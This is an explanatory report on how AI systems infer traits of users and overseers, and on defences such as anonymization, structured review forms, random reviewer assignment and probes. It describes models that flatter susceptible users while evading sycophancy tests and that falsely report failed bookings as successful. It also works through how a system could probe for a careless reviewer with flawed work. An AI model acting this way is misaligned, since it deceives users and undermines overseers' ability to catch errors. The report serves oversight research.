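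The model learned to tell the two groups apart. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The researchers got similar results when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. This model scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before the training, because nothing in those tests identified a user as susceptible.

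Language models played the users in this experiment, and each conversation began with a written description of the user's character, so the model being trained didn't have to work out over many rounds who was susceptible. The result shows that rewarding a model for approval can teach it to treat susceptible people differently once it can recognize them, but not how often this happens with real people.

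Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to single out than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer and so can learn only what works on raters in general. They make an exception for raters who talk with the model, because the conversation reveals something about them. The same exception applies to overseers who exchange messages with the system.

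### How overseers differ from study participants

Most participants in these studies were members of the public giving opinions on subjects that didn't affect them. An overseer usually knows the subject, is responsible for the decision and has reason to be suspicious of the system.

Training seems to help people resist persuasion by AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people did a short exercise in which they played a language model in training. Across three scenarios, AI systems then persuaded them significantly less often than they persuaded people who hadn't done the exercise. But in the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to side with the assistant against the experts, even though they rated its competence lower.

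Warnings have been less effective. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people a pop-up warning alongside political ads tailored to their personality. In three studies, the tailored ads were still more persuasive. Matz and colleagues found no significant difference when they told some participants that an AI had written their ads for particular personalities. But a forewarned overseer can ask for evidence or consult a colleague, whereas someone looking at an ad can only accept or ignore it.

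The biggest difference between the political experiments and oversight is that overseers can often test the work they judge. If a program crashes when the reviewer runs it, a persuasive description of the program won't help much. Political opinions can't be tested this way, so the political experiments probably overstate how far arguments alone could sway a reviewer who checks the work.

That protection disappears when the overseer doesn't or can't check. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, users of a booking assistant couldn't see whether a booking had gone through. The model learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded. None of the users could check, so the model didn't need to learn anything about them individually.

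The flood-barrier experiment also gave people no way to check the arguments. After the chat, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, and the decision had no real consequences, so these figures can't be applied directly to overseers. Still, they suggest that a system can greatly influence people who depend on it for information, whether or not it knows anything about them.

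None of these experiments tested people who were tired or in a hurry. The British participants spent an average of nine minutes on a single political conversation, while an overseer may have a long queue of work to approve. Although tiredness is temporary, a habit of approving the last items of the day without reading them can last for years. Information about such a habit could be more useful to a system than accurate scores on all five personality traits.

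## Reducing what a model can learn about a person

The easiest protection is to remove personal details from a message before the model reads it. Companies sell software that finds and blanks out names, places, dates and similar items. Staab and colleagues ran one such tool, from Microsoft's Azure service, on the Reddit comments in their dataset. They set it to remove more than usual, including every number, organization and event it recognized and even words like "husband". GPT-4 then guessed the commenters' traits again from the remaining text.

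The model still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%, although the tool should have removed every mention of a place. For the five traits in this test, the tool's effect depended on how hard people had found each trait to infer.

| Difficulty for human readers | GPT-4 on the original text | GPT-4 after blanking out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (more or less stated) | 85% | 44% |
| 2 | 78% | 59% |
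| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 4 (usually needs a search engine) | 84% | 53% |
| 5 | 69% | 62% |

The tool helped most when authors had almost stated the trait. It also helped at level 4, where the clue is often the name of something, such as a local event. At level 5, the whole difference comes from one of 13 labels. *Beyond PII* (2025) likewise describes such tools as not very effective against implicit clues, such as a landmark that reveals a city. The tool therefore mostly removes details that a careful overseer would have left out.

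### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can find the indirect clues that these tools miss, because it can make the same inferences as the model it is defending against. The researchers behind the Reddit test later used this idea to build a method that works in a loop:

1. One model guesses the author's traits and explains which clues it used.
2. A second model, which can be a copy of the first, rewrites the passages that contain those clues.
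3. The first model guesses again from the new text, and the loop repeats until it finds nothing more or reaches a set number of rounds.

Another model usually compares each rewrite with the original and scores how readable it is, how much of the meaning it keeps, and whether it adds anything false.

The loop works best with a powerful model, which usually means sending the private text to an AI company. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, avoided this by training a small version of Llama 3 on examples from GPT-4o. Their system, SEAL, guesses, rewrites and scores on the user's own computer. Rewriting can lose some of the original meaning. In their example, to hide that an author writes software, SEAL changed "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!" The Azure tool left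 the sentence unchanged.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a similar small model by trial and error. The model wrote eight versions of each text, and the training rewarded those that revealed less about the writer while keeping the meaning. They compared it with other methods on 723 ordinary comments and 500 harder texts with only indirect clues. GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, guessed eight traits and scored how much meaning was left, from 0 to 1.

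| Method | Guesses right, ordinary comments | Meaning left | Guesses right, harder texts | Meaning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Azure tool | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% | 0.60 | 42.0% | 0.57 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

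Every gain in privacy beyond the Claude loop removed a good deal of meaning from the text. An overseer could accept that in small talk but not in a correction, where a vaguer sentence may lead the system to fix the wrong thing. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that loops of this kind can ruin a text's usefulness when they run on small local models. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) criticizes current methods for setting the balance between privacy and usefulness in advance, and proposes letting people specify what they need for each task.

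The averages also hide large differences between traits. At its best balance, GRASP cut GLM-5's accuracy on location in the ordinary comments from 47% to 5%, but accuracy on income rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. A few words often reveal a city, while signs of income may be spread over the whole text. In the most private version, accuracy on gender was 25%. Random guessing would get about 50%, so GLM-5 must often have declined to guess or been misled by false clues. Forcing it to choose could probably bring its accuracy closer to 50%.

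Another method, TRACE, gives the rewriting model a list of the words that most influenced the guess. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested it on comments from the same collection. GPT-4o guessed 71% of the traits correctly from the original comments, 42% after the ordinary loop and 34% after TRACE.

Language models playing invented people wrote all of these comments, so the results may not carry over to an overseer's messages. The eight traits also don't include the ones that would matter most in oversight. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say that protecting other traits, such as health or politics, would require new training. Rewriting can't hide some traits at all. If a reviewer asks what a hash function is, no rewording can hide the gap in their knowledge and still get them an answer.

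### Narrowing the channel

A stricter measure is to replace free text with a form. If the form has four options, one answer can carry at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

A reviewer's choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, and it reaches this limit only if all four are equally common. Suppose a reviewer approves 70% of the work, asks for minor changes to 15% and major changes to 10%, and rejects 5%. Each answer then carries about 1.3 bits, mostly about the work. If a twentieth of that information reflected the reviewer's habits, a system would need at least 76 decisions to identify which of 32 possible weaknesses the reviewer has. The system may learn more if it can see how long each decision took, so the organization should deliver the answers in batches at fixed times.

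However, a form doesn't hide carelessness, because the approvals reveal it. In the earlier example, nine of the ten reviewers check 90% of the work and the tenth checks 10%. If a system knowingly submits flawed work to one of them, each approval multiplies the odds that this is the careless reviewer by nine. The probability rises from 10% to 50% after one approval, 90% after two and 99% after three. Testing people this way is risky for the system, since a careful reviewer will usually catch the first attempt.

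An organization can make a system's knowledge of its reviewers much less useful by choosing the reviewer at random after the system has submitted its work. This takes little effort, and even a system that knows who is careless can't save its flawed work for that person.

The main drawback of a form is that the overseer can't explain a correction. Identifying the faulty line in a 1,000-line program takes about ten bits, or five answers with four options each, and still doesn't show what is wrong with the line. Extra fields for the line number and the type of error would solve part of the problem. They add many bits, but nearly all of them describe the program rather than the overseer. For anything more complicated, the overseer could explain the problem to a colleague, who would pass on the instruction in standard wording. This takes longer, and the colleague may get it wrong.

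Organizations can also limit how much any one person interacts with the system. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that leaks of personal traits can build up over repeated interactions. If ten overseers take turns, each will take 120 working days instead of 12 to reach the 59 rounds estimated earlier as enough for fairly accurate guesses about their personality.

But rotation also gives the system ten chances to find someone whose traits are easy to infer. Rotation works better if the system isn't told who is on duty, though a model may still recognize an overseer who has published a lot from their writing. Someone who sees the system only one day in ten is also less likely to notice a gradual change in its behavior.

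If a system keeps no memory across sessions, its overseer has to repeat preferences and corrections each time. Deleting the chat history may not remove all the information about a person, since names and comments often survive in shared files, and a developer may put the same information back by training the next version on old transcripts.

### Refusing to profile people

Developers can train a model to refuse requests to guess a person's traits. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models rarely refused. Models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter. In 2026, Yan and colleagues still described profiling requests as harmless-looking prompts that don't trigger refusals.

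More recent figures come from a related task, identifying people by name. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents anonymous records along with other material that contained overlapping clues. When they asked who the person was, GPT-5 gave the right name in 19 of 20 cases, so it refused at most once. When they asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Refusal training would do little here, because the request looks innocent. Instructions to respect privacy reduced the problem but also made the agents worse at their task.

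Writers can also make a model refuse to profile them by adding short strings of text to their comments. Yan and colleagues used an automated search to find such strings. With the strings added, four open models guessed correctly less than 7% of the time. If an attacker replaced each refusal with a random guess, the figure would be 13% to 18%. The search needs the probabilities a model gives to its next words, so the researchers couldn't use it against GPT-4o or Gemini.

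For an overseer, a more basic weakness of refusals is that they don't limit what the model does with its own guesses. They only stop other people from using the model to profile someone. A model trained to refuse more often may look more private without inferring any less, as with Llama 2's refusals to name a user's gender.

### Showing people what the model believes

Displaying the user model lets people see guesses that the chatbot would never mention. The nineteen people who tried Chen and colleagues' dashboard strongly wanted to see the readings (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to be able to change them (6.0). Five said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. One said, "It makes me analyze how I was speaking." This suggests that a display could help people notice what they reveal, though the study didn't measure whether they revealed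 less.

The controls can work against privacy, because a user who corrects a wrong inference gives the model accurate information. That helps someone who wants better clothing advice, but an overseer may prefer to leave the mistake uncorrected.

A display can also lead people to trust the system without good reason. Ten of the nineteen people linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its guesses about them were, and trust tended to rise when the guesses were right. But a system that correctly guesses a reviewer's age is no more likely to be honest about its work. It may be safer to show the readings to a separate security team, which could check whether the system has begun to treat one reviewer differently.

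Such a team would need probes for more than demographics, such as one for "this reviewer rarely checks the code". With a closed model, the organization would depend on the developer to train and run that probe.

### Building systems that don't model people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, argues for more research on AI systems that work without models of people. Such a system might solve problems in physics or engineering while learning as little as possible about people. If it knows almost nothing about how people think, it will have trouble manipulating them.

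This approach could also make a system easier to monitor. Researchers may find it very hard to tell from a model's activations whether it is thinking about a person to help them or to manipulate them. It should be easier to distinguish thoughts about people from thoughts about physics, so a monitor for a physics system could treat any detailed reasoning about people as a warning sign.

Limiting what a model can learn about people has serious drawbacks. Many useful jobs, from teaching to customer service, require an understanding of people. Human oversight also teaches a system about people, especially when overseers judge its reasoning as well as its answers. A developer who avoids this kind of feedback loses one way to catch bad reasoning. The system would then have to learn to reason largely by trial and error, and its reasoning might be harder for people to understand. The protection also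 might not last, because a very capable system with goals in the outside world would have a reason to learn about the people in it.

A more immediate obstacle is that today's language models learn from text people wrote, and inferring the author helps them predict the next word. Removing psychology books and personal diaries from the training data wouldn't change this, because even product reviews and comments in computer code carry clues about their authors. Fully carrying out the proposal would mean replacing general language models for the task with something like AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

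A partial version is more practical. If a task is precisely defined and a program can check the result, an organization can use a specialized system that never exchanges messages with anyone, and keep the language model and its precautions for work that needs conversation.

### Checking a measure with a stronger model

The basic check is to run an inference test before and after applying the measure, using the same texts, traits and answer key, and then repeat it with a stronger model. Results from Yan and colleagues show why the repeat is necessary. GPT-4o did all the rewriting, and several models then tried to guess the writers' traits.

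| Guessing model | Original text | After the ordinary loop | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 44.9% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 54.5% | 35.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 36.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% |

In tests of the ordinary loop, Llama 2 could still guess 28% of the traits, while Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 44% from the same texts. Testing only with Llama 2 would therefore underestimate how much a model can still infer. Models released since may well do better still.

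A stronger model can also pick up clues that a rewrite has only disguised. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained one version of their system with a reward for making a small model guess wrong, and the standard version with a reward for making it unsure. On the harder texts, GLM-5 got 43.0% of the traits right when the first version had rewritten them and 37.7% when the standard version had. The researchers explain that the first version had learned to reword clues just enough to fool the small model. That version also kept texts more useful (0.84 against 0.77), so lighter editing may account for some of the gap in accuracy.

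The test should make the model guess every time and compare its accuracy with the base rate, because otherwise a refusal to guess could be mistaken for protection. It should include the traits the organization is worried about. To test a form or a rotation scheme, the guessing model should get everything the real system would receive, including the times of the decisions and any names in shared files. For refusals and displays, the test should instead measure the system's behavior, such as whether it makes more errors for reviewers who seem careless.

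A good test result can become outdated, because anyone who keeps a transcript can give it to a better model later. Organizations that store their overseers' conversations should repeat the test when stronger models come out, or delete the conversations they no longer need.
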